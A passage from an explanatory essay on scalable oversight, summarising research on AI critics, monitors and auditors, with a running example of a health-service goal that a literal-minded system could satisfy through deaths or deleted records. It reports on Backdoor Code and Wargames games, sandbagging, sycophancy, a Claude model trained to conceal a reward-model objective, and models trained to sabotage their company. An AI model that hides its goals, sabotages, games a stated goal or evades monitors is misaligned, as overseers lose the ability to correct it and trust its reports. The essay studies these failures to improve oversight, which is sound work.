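Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI described a critic for code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. The team then trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, on people's ratings of critiques. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors paid to review the code, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques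 to human ones 63% of the time.

The critic also found problems that people had not been looking for. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, second reviewers who could read the critique rated the answer substantially lower 24% of the time. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

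CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than people did. Across the project, the models that invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones, because a longer list is more likely to include a real bug. Contractors working with the critic invented fewer problems than the critic did alone. A developer could make a goal critic produce longer lists too, as long as people had the time and knowledge to reject the bad objections.

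Both studies also tried weaker critics. Saunders and colleagues had models of several sizes criticise one another's summaries. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, and their own summaries were harder to criticise, so a small critic reviewing a large model was at a disadvantage on both counts. McAleese and colleagues trained critics that had used only a fraction of GPT-4's pre-training compute, and the smaller ones missed more of the inserted bugs. The researchers roughly estimated that a model without specific training in writing critiques would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many bugs as a model with it. Because people inserted the bugs, the result is weaker evidence about mistakes that a stronger system would make on its own.

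In the later paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, critics had accepted the answer's framing instead of checking it in 85% to 100% of the reviews that endorsed a wrong answer, and had worked through the problem afresh in 95% to 100% of the reviews that reached the right verdict. A critic that assumes fewer recorded days of illness means healthier people has accepted the health system's framing and will probably approve the goal. It would do better to work out for itself what could make the number fall.

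### Critics that cannot solve the problem

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on the asymmetry between solving and refuting. Eight models each wrote a question and a proposed answer in 44 areas of mathematics. The other seven models attempted each question, and the model that wrote it looked for errors in their answers. A panel of models ruled on each alleged error, and people decided the cases on which the panel split. An answer counted as correct if nobody established an error in it. Marro, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this method can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right, since the critics who tried may have missed an error.

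The researchers then used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as a proxy for ground truth. Measured against its judgments, the eight models' own answers were correct 16% to 99% of the time, while their verdicts in critiques matched GPT-5.4's 88% to 96% of the time. The weakest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered only 15.7% of questions correctly but scored 95.3% on critiques. The paper concludes that catching errors is substantially easier than avoiding them.

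GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement score is slightly higher than GPT-5.2's 94.4%, even though GPT-5.2 is vastly more capable. This suggests that agreement doesn't measure much skill, so the high score may not be good news for weak critics. Agreement is the share of critiques on which GPT-5.4 reached the same verdict as the critic. If nearly all the critiques call for the same verdict, a critic can score well without being able to tell good answers from bad ones.

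The paper's F1 scores indicate that this happened. F1 ignores cases where both models return the negative verdict. If there are no such cases, an agreement rate of $a$ produces an F1 score of $2a/(1+a)$. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this gives $2 \times 0.953 / 1.953 = 0.976$, exactly the score in the paper, and the formula matches the other seven models' scores to within about 0.001. So almost all the agreement was on the positive verdict, and a critic that gave that verdict every time would have scored about as well or better. Base rates inflate these figures so much that they cannot show whether GPT-3.5 Turbo can tell a sound answer from a flawed one.

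The most natural explanation is that nearly all the critiques counted were claims of error. In that case, agreement measures how often an alleged error is real, and the high rates still show that a model is usually right when it points to a specific mistake in mathematics. This fits another result in the study, in which the panel upheld about 92% of the errors that question authors alleged in other models' answers.

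GPT-3.5 Turbo often missed errors in its own work. Each model had to check its own question and answer before submitting them, with up to five attempts per topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced material that passed its own check in 43 of the 44 topics, but other models then found a disqualifying flaw in 35 of those. The same thing happened in 29 topics with Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, and in none with the four strongest models. Reviewing one's own work may be unusually hard, but a stronger system's mistakes are presumably harder to spot than GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

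Wrong answers also survived the full process. Of 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, 4.2% contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14.5% to 18.3% when one answer came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and at most 0.4% among the four strongest models. The low rate among strong models is encouraging, although two models that make the same mistake will not contradict each other.

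### When the stronger model acts on the criticism

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, a stronger model revised its answers after reading a weaker model's comments, which only had to be useful to the stronger model. The researchers paired a 3.8-billion-parameter version of Phi-4 with the 14-billion-parameter one, and for the AIME they paired Qwen models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 16 attempts.

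| Test | First attempt, alone | First attempt, with critic | 16 attempts, alone | 16 attempts, with critic | 16 attempts, worst critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 | 88.0 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 | not tested |

The first-attempt gain is large on IFEval and small elsewhere. On the AIME, it is two more problems out of 60. For the last column, the researchers looked for a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and applied it to all the attempts. On the science questions, this lowered accuracy the most at four attempts, where the stronger model solved 68.2% of problems with the bad critique and 74.8% with no critic.

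On IFEval, scores rose by ten points even with the worst critiques, so much of the improvement there may come from a second attempt, whatever the critic wrote. The study did not test the stronger model revising its answer without a critic, so the two effects can't be separated. The study also counted a comment as useful if it only pointed in the right direction, for example by suggesting that a condition was missing. The stronger model could supply the rest from its own knowledge. Such a hint would be much less useful to people rewriting the health-service goal.

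### Goals have no answer key

The studies of mathematics and code had known answers to check their critics against. The AIME has official answers, and the contractors who planted bugs in ChatGPT's code had recorded them. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* also trained its stronger models on critiques, keeping only those followed by a correct revised answer, which requires knowing the correct answer.

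When McAleese and colleagues trained critics without planted bugs as a reference, the critics did much worse. The researchers suspect this was because raters agreed less often about which critiques were better. Developers could plant flaws in goals too, perhaps by deleting a clause that protects patients' lives and testing whether a critic notices. But that would measure how well critics find flaws people already know about, which aren't the ones people most need help finding.

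The closest evidence on criticism without an answer key comes from philosophy. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of arguments about subjects such as ethics, politics and AI safety, rated them by hand, and tested how well models could rank critiques of the same argument. Random guessing scored 0.173 on their measure of ranking error. GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.158) and Phi-4 (0.162) were barely better, while GPT-5 did far better, at 0.080. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. The researchers' best guess is that models learn this kind of reasoning mainly from training on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to judging critiques.

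One example shows that a capable model can rate a bad objection highly. The argument in question is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and so he ought to marry Madeline. The critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection is mistaken because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The human raters gave the critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

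Ranking other people's critiques differs from finding flaws, and some objections to a goal are much easier to settle than a dispute in moral philosophy. But Marro and colleagues warn against extending their method to fields where errors do not come with locally checkable evidence, and they say its use in ethical reasoning and policy analysis remains an open question. Much of the health-service goal falls into those areas. Whether ending a screening programme would be harmful depends on forecasts about patients and on how people weigh a longer life against more years of knowing they are ill.

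## How fast does scrutiny fail as the capability gap grows?

Scrutiny is worthless once the critic objects to flawed goals no more often than to sound ones. If a critic objects to 60% of flawed goals and 60% of sound ones, its objections don't help people judge whether a particular goal is safe.

A critic's approval loses most of its value well before that point. Suppose people think the health-service goal is as likely as not to have a dangerous implication, and the critic then reports nothing. With recall $R$ and false alarm rate $F$, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the goal is flawed anyway:

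$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{no objection}) = \frac{1-R}{(1-R)+(1-F)}$$

If the chance of a flaw is initially 50% and the critic's false alarm rate is 10%, a report of no flaw lowers that chance to 10% when recall is 90%, but only to 44% when recall is 30%. Once recall has dropped to 10%, the report leaves the chance at 50%.

The starting odds also matter. If nine in ten goals of this kind were flawed, a goal in which even the critic with 90% recall found nothing would still have a 50% chance of being flawed.

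As the capability gap grows, a critic's objections stay useful for longer than its approval. An objection from the critic with 30% recall raises the chance that a goal is flawed from 50% to 75%, and people can read the objection and check it. If they could recognise every false objection, false alarms would only waste their time. But the critic's silence would still be weak evidence, because a goal that drew no valid objection would have a 41% chance of being flawed. People should therefore keep reading a critic's objections long after the gap has become too wide for them to rely on its approval.

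### Oversight as a game

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight weakens as the capability gap grows. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a usually more capable opponent that tries to get past it. Language models played each other in both roles, and each model received two ratings per game, one for each role, since a model can be much better at one than the other.

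The ratings follow the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins. If the overseen player's rating is $d$ points above the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

| Overseen player's advantage ($d$) | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

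In the Elo formula, every 400 points added to the overseen player's lead multiply its odds of winning by ten. The overseer's chance of winning therefore falls smoothly, fastest while the two sides are close, and levels off near zero.

The advantage $d$ is a difference in skill at the game, but people usually know only how far apart two models are in general ability. Engels and colleagues used each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, as a rough measure of general ability. They modelled how skill at a game depends on general ability as a line with two bends. Below some level of general ability, a model can't really play the game and its rating stays at a floor. Above that level, its rating rises in a straight line until it reaches a ceiling, where extra ability no longer helps. Noughts and crosses has a low ceiling because two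 perfect players always draw. All three stages appeared in a simple counting game that the researchers used as a trial run.

The slope of the middle stretch determines how much a general gap matters. Let $\Delta$ be the gap in general rating, $m$ the slope of the overseen player's line, and $A$ the lead that the overseer would have at this game over an opponent of equal general ability. While both players are on the sloping part of their lines,

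$$d = m\Delta - A$$

With a slope of 1, a model that gains 400 points of general rating becomes ten times as hard to oversee, measured in odds. With a slope of 0.5 it becomes about three times as hard, and with a slope of 0 the gap makes no difference. If both sides improve together and the overseer's line is steeper, its lead $A$ grows, and oversight across the same gap gets easier with each generation of models.

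### Results from four games

Mafia tests whether a group of players can identify the one hidden opponent among them. Debate tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer after two models argue opposite sides. Backdoor Code tests whether a reviewer notices a fault that another model hid in a program. Wargames tests whether a monitor can keep an AI system under its company's control in a role-played story.

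| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Overseen player's rating as general ability rises | Overseer's success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slowly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The success rates assume oversight through the best number of intermediate steps. At each step, a model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Having the weakest model oversee the strongest directly would do no better.

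Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge that guessed would be right 50% of the time. At this gap the judge does only 1.7 percentage points better than that, so its scrutiny is very close to worthless.

Wargames has the lowest figure, 9.4%, even though the overseen player's line is mostly flat, meaning that a wider gap does little to help that player. The low figure presumably reflects how badly weak monitors do at this game against almost anyone. A developer who looked only at the slopes would mistake Wargames for one of the safer games.

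The slope for Backdoor Code is steep mainly because more capable models wrote working backdoors more often. Among the models tested, reviewers were no more likely to miss a working backdoor when a more capable model had written it.

The Backdoor Code figure also can't show whether scrutiny is worthless, because the game measures something like recall but not the false alarm rate. Under the rules that Engels and colleagues describe, the reviewer wins by flagging a program that contains a working backdoor. A reviewer that flagged every program would win every round, but its reports would be useless to anyone with a mixture of sound and faulty code.

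All four success rates are projections. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap tested was 274 points. Engels and colleagues reached 400 by extending the fitted lines and assuming that neither side hits a ceiling. That assumption matters a lot in Backdoor Code, where even the strongest authors did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest reviewers, so the fall to 10.0% happens in a range without data. If the authors' line levels off there, reviewers would do better than projected.

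### From games to goals

Goal critique is easier than the games in one way and harder in another. Engels and colleagues prompted the overseen models to act as adversaries, whereas the health system states its goal sincerely, so the critic doesn't face an opponent trying to hide the flaw. But a model playing the hidden opponent in Mafia has a secret role that it may reveal by mistake. If the health system's reasoning has never covered its goal's effect on screening programmes, the critic has to find that flaw without such clues.

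Chatbot Arena is also a doubtful measure of the capability gap that matters here. People may vote for an answer because it is friendly or well laid out, and neither quality helps a model work out how a health service would respond to a target. The strongest model tested was a version of GPT-4o, and most of the experiments took place between February and April 2025, so a 400-point gap between two models from late 2026 might have quite different effects.

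Above all, none of the four games is about goals, so nobody knows the slopes for finding a goal's dangerous implications. They probably vary by the kind of flaw. Almost any competent critic can see that a death ends a person's days of illness, however capable the health system is. For flaws this obvious, the critic probably reaches its ceiling early and the system's line is nearly flat, so scrutiny could still work across a very large gap. But the system's line could stay steep over a wide range of capability for flaws like the migraine drug, which only a more capable system would come up with.

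The results therefore don't give a single gap at which scrutiny fails. Suppose developers want a 90% success rate, which requires the overseer's rating at the task to be about 382 points above its opponent's. Suppose also that the overseer would lead an opponent of equal general ability by 600 points. It can then tolerate a gap in general ability of 218 points if the opponent's slope is 1, 436 points if the slope is 0.5, and 109 points if the slope is 2. These inputs are invented, but slopes borrowed from Mafia would be no more realistic for goals. Even within Debate, the slopes depended on the questions. Judges with more general ability did better on three sets of questions, but their results were mostly flat on the fourth, which consisted of yes-or-no questions.

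### Measuring the threshold with planted flaws

Developers could directly measure the capability gap at which scrutiny of goals fails. They would take goals that specialists had accepted after long review and edit some so that each contained one known dangerous implication. Critics of varying ability would then read a mixture of edited and unedited goals without being told which were edited.

The developers would need the unedited goals to measure the false alarm rate. They would plot recall and false alarms against the capability gap, and scrutiny would be worthless where the two curves met. They would need to set their limit at a much smaller gap. For example, if a goal is as likely to be flawed as not and the false alarm rate is 10%, recall must be at least 78% for the chance of a flaw to fall to 20% when the critic raises no objection.

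They would also have to vary the ability of the system that states the goal. This is hard because the list of correct objections changes with the system. The migraine drug is a danger only if the system can discover what the drug does. The same stated goal could therefore have three dangerous implications when a weak system pursues it and ten when a strong one does. If a critic found the same three each time, its recall would fall from 100% to 30%.

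The closest existing measurement uses questions with known answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge answers from all 15. To make the comparison fair, they measured error detection only on questions that every model had answered wrongly at least once. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

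Even if this judge never raised a false alarm, the chance of an error when it raised no objection would fall from 50% to 24% for the weaker author, but only to 45% for the stronger one. A rejection was probably still some evidence of an error, because judges also rejected fewer correct answers when the author was strong, and their false alarm rates approached zero.

Zhou and colleagues found that when weak models wrote solutions, they often contradicted themselves or made other surface errors. Strong models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, producing a tidy but wrong solution. A stronger system's goal might likewise be clear and consistent but rest on one bad assumption.

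Hard questions also led judges to reject correct answers, because judges often compared an answer with their own solution, which was sometimes wrong. On the hard problem set, 39.1% of these mistaken rejections involved an error in the judge's own solution. A large capability gap could therefore harm a goal critic in two ways, since stronger authors lower its recall and difficult subjects raise its false alarm rate.

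A somewhat better judge didn't help much in the worst cases. On hard mathematics problems, judges' average accuracy on right and wrong answers levelled off at about 65%, where chance is 50%, and on hard questions in the other two fields it hardly rose with the judge's ability. When strong models wrote the answers, GPT-4o was only slightly more useful than a 7-billion-parameter model for filtering out wrong ones. The judges gave one-word verdicts on questions with answer keys, so the exact numbers won't carry over to goals. The design would still work well for goals, because it varies the judge and the answering model independently and records errors on good and bad answers separately.

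### Which flaws to plant

Experiment proposals are more like goals than mathematics answers are, because a reader has to work out what would happen if someone carried them out. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) took proposals from published machine-learning papers and planted one flaw in each, usually by changing about 2% of the text. Claude Opus 5 identified the original in 77.9% of 1,858 pairs. A pair counted as correct only if the model chose the original in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

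A goal critic seldom has a sound version to compare with the flawed one. Every model in this study did worse when it scored each proposal separately than when it saw both together. Opus 5, one of the strongest models tested, gave the original the higher score in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A trusted critic would probably be a weaker model.

The absolute scores depend on which flaws Ebadian and colleagues kept. They removed pairs that a group of models found easy, which lowered everyone's results. Even so, they call their accuracies optimistic for real oversight, because real proposals can have several interacting weaknesses and no matched version to compare with. Testers could also move a threshold for goals a long way by planting easier or harder flaws.

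Testers would also need to check that the planted flaws were real. Reviewers with graduate training examined a sample of the pairs, and from their judgments Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of all the flaws were valid. In the sampled pairs that all three of the strongest models in the baseline comparison had failed, only 66% of the flaws were valid. Reviewers who rejected a flaw mostly agreed that the edit changed the experiment, but not that the change clearly made the experiment worse. Flaws planted in goals would raise the same problem. If testers removed a requirement to screen for slow cancers, a critic might reasonably see no harm in the removal, and the test would count that as a miss.

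Other experiments with planted flaws show how much recall depends on the flaw:

- In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model looked for planted flaws in 24 medical prediction models by querying them. It ran three audits of each and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses involved the same flaw, which was the smallest of those that reversed the effect of a medical factor. A simple script found all 24, so these were not flaws that called for much insight. The auditor could also test its suspicions, which a critic of goals can't do.
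- *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) planted flaws in studies of climate policy. Its model caught 86% to 91% of the flaws that were present in the text but only 45% of those created by leaving something out.
- *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) planted failures in machine-written training data. With an 8-billion-parameter author, a 14-billion-parameter judge caught 89.0% of contradictions with the source but 42.4% of poor instructions. A 35-billion-parameter judge caught 89.9% and 28.1%.

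The last result is a warning for goal critics because the paper attributes the low recall on poor instructions to the need to reason about what an instruction is meant to achieve, and the larger judge was no better at this. The study also found that recall rose with the size of the author model, the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues found. For contradictions, the smaller judge's recall was only 20.3% when the author model had 1.7 billion parameters. Perhaps very small models failed to write the flaws they were asked for, leaving the judge little to find. If so, a test of goals that used weak models to plant the flaws could make critics look worse than they are.

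A single recall curve for all flaws would therefore mislead developers, who would need separate curves for contradictions, omissions and harmful strategies. For some of these flaws, general ability may be the wrong variable to plot recall against. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found no detectable link between capability and what nine monitoring models missed, though a sample that small could reveal only a large effect.

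### Testing the whole procedure

Some alignment researchers propose testing an entire oversight procedure with deliberately flawed cases. To test a procedure for reviewing goals, a red team (people assigned to defeat the procedure) would train a strong model to write goals that the critic approves but that the testers know to be harmful. The developers would fix the procedure each time the red team succeeded, then test it again. If the red team kept failing despite serious effort, the developers would have some reason to trust the procedure against models of similar ability. This is a harder test than a fixed set of planted flaws, because the flawed goals adapt to the critic's weaknesses. It is also harsher than reviewing a sincere system's goals, since such a system would not choose its words to get past the critic.

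The testers need some independent way of knowing that a goal is harmful. They could give the critic less information than they have, for instance by using old official targets whose side effects only became clear later. But those side effects may be described in the critic's training data, in which case the test would measure recall rather than foresight. The testers could avoid this problem by using invented institutions, but they would then have to invent the side effects too.

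The main weakness of every such test is still that testers can plant only flaws they can think of. A critic could catch every planted rule that rewards deleting records and miss all flaws like the one in the migraine drug example.

A strong model could plant some of the flaws that testers can't think of. It might devise a harmful strategy and explain it to the testers, who would confirm the harm and withhold the explanation from the critic. This would extend the test to flaws that people can recognise once someone points them out. But the strong model would have to exist already, and the system that developers eventually want to examine may be further ahead of its critic than any author in the test. Developers would then have to extrapolate their curve, as Engels and colleagues did from 274 points to 400.

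## When a critic misses a flaw, is it too weak or badly informed?

A critic can miss a flaw because it lacks information, but in the Elo results a missed flaw counts as a failure of skill. Suppose two health systems sincerely state the same goal, reducing "days people spend ill", in the same words. One interprets the phrase as a doctor would, while the other takes it literally and counts a death as a success because it ends an illness. Even a highly capable critic couldn't tell the two systems apart from their statements alone.

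In *The Oversight Gap*, Xin Xu of Carnegie Mellon University works out how much this kind of problem limits a monitor. In the paper's main example, a customer of a chatbot service with many customers asks for a personal detail, such as their delivery address, and the chatbot gives one. A monitor reads the exchange and decides whether to release it. If the chatbot has given out another customer's address by mistake, the exchange can look exactly like a correct one. The leak shows only when someone changes the other customer's data, runs the request again and sees a different answer.

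Computer scientists call this a 2-safety hyperproperty, meaning it takes two runs to demonstrate a violation. Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) is similar, since it consists of a difference in how a model performs between two situations.

### The limit on a single reading

Xu scores monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks they block and the share of clean exchanges they approve. Guessing scores 50%. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of exchanges that a clean system produces and $P_1$ the distribution that a leaking system produces. Then any monitor $M$ that reads a single exchange satisfies

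$$\text{BA}(M) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two distributions are. It is 0 if every exchange is as likely to be produced by one system as by the other, and 1 if no exchange could come from both.

To prove the bound, let $A$ be the set of exchanges that a monitor approves. The monitor's balanced accuracy is then $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}[P_0(A) - P_1(A)]$, and TV is by definition the largest value of the difference in brackets over all sets. For a goal critic, the bound means that recall minus the false alarm rate cannot exceed TV. TV is 0 for the two health systems, so every critic will object to both equally often.

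The bound also lets Xu divide a monitor's errors by cause:

$$1 - \text{BA}(M) = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\text{TV}}_{\text{cannot be seen}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{TV} - \text{TV}_H)}_{\text{not known}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{TV}_H - \text{BA}(M)}_{\text{not used}}$$

Here $\text{TV}_H$ is the largest difference that a monitor could detect with the knowledge it has. If a leaked address looks just like the customer's own, nobody can see the leak. But if the chatbot replies "your delivery address is O+", anyone who knows what an address looks like can see the error, so a monitor that approves the reply has failed to use its knowledge. To isolate the effect of missing knowledge, Xu secretly chose one ordinary-looking value to mark the leaks. A monitor that knew this value could have caught every leak, but the models, which didn't know it, scored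 49.8%.

### Nine models and a 20-line program

Xu tested nine models on 40 kinds of personal detail, varying how often the leaked value was of the wrong kind. When none of the leaked values were of the wrong kind, all nine models scored about 50%, the best any monitor could do. When all of them were, the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%, while a 20-line program that checked each value against a list of possible ones scored 100%. More capable models did not do detectably better.

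When Xu added one sentence to the instructions telling the monitors to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, the average for the seven models in this test rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to a perfect score. Xu has no explanation for the remaining 16 points, and capability may account for some of them.

Another experiment used leaks that were invisible in a single exchange. Some monitors also received a second run or the customer's true record, and some received an explicit rule for comparing the values. The table gives their average balanced accuracy.

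| What the monitor had | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 50.5% | 50.4% (second run imagined) |
| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One exchange and the true record | 68.2% | 100.0% |

Imagining the second run was useless because the models mostly repeated the value they had just read. The imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick from the four possible values. Every case was undecidable, but the models chose the option of answering that they could not verify it only 12.6% of the time.

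These results come from a narrow task and only nine models. The strongest were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are far behind the models of late 2026. Capability also could make little difference, because a 20-line program can do the task perfectly. Checking a hard mathematical proof is different, because a judge can have every line and still be unable to follow the argument.

The extra information did not help every monitor. Xu repeated the experiment with sycophancy, where a model agrees with whatever opinion the user has expressed. Monitors that read a single exchange were again at chance. Those given two runs and a rule averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini had been nearly perfect on leaks but was at chance on sycophancy, so a developer who tested it only on leaks would have badly overestimated its ability as a monitor.

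Xu also describes a flaw in the first version of the benchmark. Two frontier models had reviewed all 40 pairs of values and certified that a single exchange gave no clue to which value was the leak. A simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Correcting this overturned three of the paper's findings. Developers who plant flaws in goals to test their critics could easily make a similar mistake, and shouldn't rely on a model to catch it.

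### A stronger judge without the evidence

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested a judge stronger than the agent it supervised. The agent edited a website to attract more signups, and the judge decided whether to keep each change. The judge could see all the files, the exact edits and its own earlier verdicts, but not the number of signups. A simulator produced that number by scoring the site on four features, including page size and the number of steps needed to sign up.

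Over three runs of six changes each, four of the nine changes that the judge accepted (44%) reduced signups, though this is a tiny sample. The judge also rejected three of the eight changes that helped. In one case it approved a new section listing the product's benefits, and signups fell by 23 because the page had become too heavy.

On a second task, success meant meeting five requirements that the judge could check in the files, such as including an email field. The same judge accepted no unhelpful changes on this task. Park and Choi conclude that what an evaluator can see matters more than how good it is, at least for goals whose success shows only in the outside world.

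The first task was a somewhat unfair test of the judge, because Park and Choi had decided how strongly each feature affected signups, and no judge could have deduced their choices. A judge of real websites could at least draw on knowledge about real people.

In the most interesting case for goal critics, the judge disagreed with the simulator and was arguably right. The agent removed the step in which new users verify their email address. Simulated signups rose by 7, but the judge rejected the change because it would inflate the total with unverified signups. This resembles deleting records to reduce recorded illness, and the judge spotted it just by reading. An evaluator that looked only at the number of signups would have kept the change. Developers who show a critic the results of pursuing a goal should therefore include results that people care about, such as deaths and untreated pain,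 as well as the number named in the goal.

### Which flaws does the wording leave out?

A goal statement read alone is like a single exchange, but a flaw in a goal usually follows from the wording together with facts about the world, as most of the health-service goal's flaws do. Nobody could work out the right leaked address by reasoning, because Xu chose the addresses at random. The wording alone shows that a death ends a person's days of illness, so a critic that misses this has failed to use the information it had, much like the judges that approved solutions with a missing step. A critic that overlooks screening may not know how screening works, and a page of background could fix that.

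The migraine drug case is harder to classify because only a very capable critic could discover the missing fact. For flaws like this, being too weak and being badly informed are much the same.

The statement also doesn't show how a particular system interprets it or what that system can do. These facts distinguish the two health systems with identical goals, and a critic can learn them only from other material.

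Developers could test whether a critic is too weak or badly informed by giving it and a stronger critic the same set of flawed and sound goals, with and without extra material. If the extra material brought the weak critic up to the strong one's level, developers could keep the model they trust and focus on informing it better. If only the strong critic improved, the weak one probably couldn't use the material.

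### What else could a critic be given?

A checklist is the easiest addition. Xu's extra sentence was in effect a checklist with one item. For the health service, the list might include three questions: would the score improve if patients died, if doctors recorded less, or if people stopped seeking care? With these, the critic would catch most of the flaws in the wording that a person can easily describe.

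But a checklist covers only what somebody has already thought of. In one of Xu's tests, monitors compared two runs and looked only at the detail the customer requested. They caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Monitors that looked for any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but they blocked 75.7% of clean exchanges because harmless details change from one run to the next.

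Simulated outcomes would have the same problem. Developers could simulate the health service under the stated goal and under current policy, then give the critic both sets of results. Xu's findings are a reason to run the simulation instead of asking the critic to imagine it. But after ten simulated years thousands of figures would differ, and someone would have to decide which differences mattered. Small harms would also take many runs to detect, because the number needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the change in an outcome's probability. A harm that became one percentage point more likely would take on the order of 10,000 runs to detect. A simulator also includes only the mechanisms its builders know about. It might include the migraine drug, but not the drug's effect on the early symptoms of heart disease.

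Developers could also show the critic how the system behaves in varied situations. They might ask the health system to write budgets for 50 imaginary regions, some with a dialysis unit whose patients will be ill for the rest of their lives. If the system keeps closing the units, this shows the critic that the system interprets the goal literally. Anthropic has released two tools, Petri and Bloom, that automate tests of behaviour. Version 2.0 of Petri added 70 scenarios and made them more realistic, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

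METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called for similar access after the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should be able to rerun the same models in similar situations, read complete transcripts, search the training data for similar incidents, and remove parts of that data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

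### What access changed in an audit

A 2025 Anthropic exercise suggests that such access can make a large difference. Researchers trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the automatic graders used in training. They taught it that these graders had 52 biases, all invented, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to conceal its objective and asked four teams to identify it.

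VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the three teams with access to the model's weights and samples of its training data succeeded. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and failed despite extensive efforts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says success depended heavily on the training data.

The fourth team might have been less skilled, and nobody can give the same people the same puzzle twice, but an AI agent can repeat a puzzle from scratch. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent repeated the audit many times and found the objective in 13% of attempts. The tools that mattered most were a search of the training data and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings,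 the success rate rose to 42%, because single agents tended to fixate on their first ideas. Pooling didn't make any individual agent more capable, so weakness can't fully explain the 13%. However, the researchers had developed the agent on this same test, which may have inflated both figures.

The model in these audits concealed its goal, whereas the health system states its goal openly. The auditors had to discover the goal, so their results are only weak evidence of how well a critic would find the dangerous implications of a goal it already knows. Training data could still help such a critic. For example, if trainers had rewarded the health system for lowering its total by closing the files of patients who missed appointments, the critic would have good reason to expect the system to use similar shortcuts again.

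Extra material helps only if the critic uses it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and gave an investigating agent 13 different sets of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour about 37% of the time. The best tools, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised the rate to above 50%. Both rates are generous because the agent could submit up to ten guesses for each model.

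Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained the evidence that the agent needed. The evidence was often there, but the agent still failed. Agents would try a useful tool five or ten times and then go back to conversation, or follow a false lead. Sometimes they saw the hidden behaviour and dismissed it as incidental.

In another test, Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company, and its automated auditor caught one of them without human help. A person caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the auditor had scored as most concerning. In those two cases, the auditor had found useful evidence but hadn't drawn the right conclusion from it. People reviewing the health-service goal might also learn more from a critic's working notes than from its final list of objections.

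### Models trained to oversee other models

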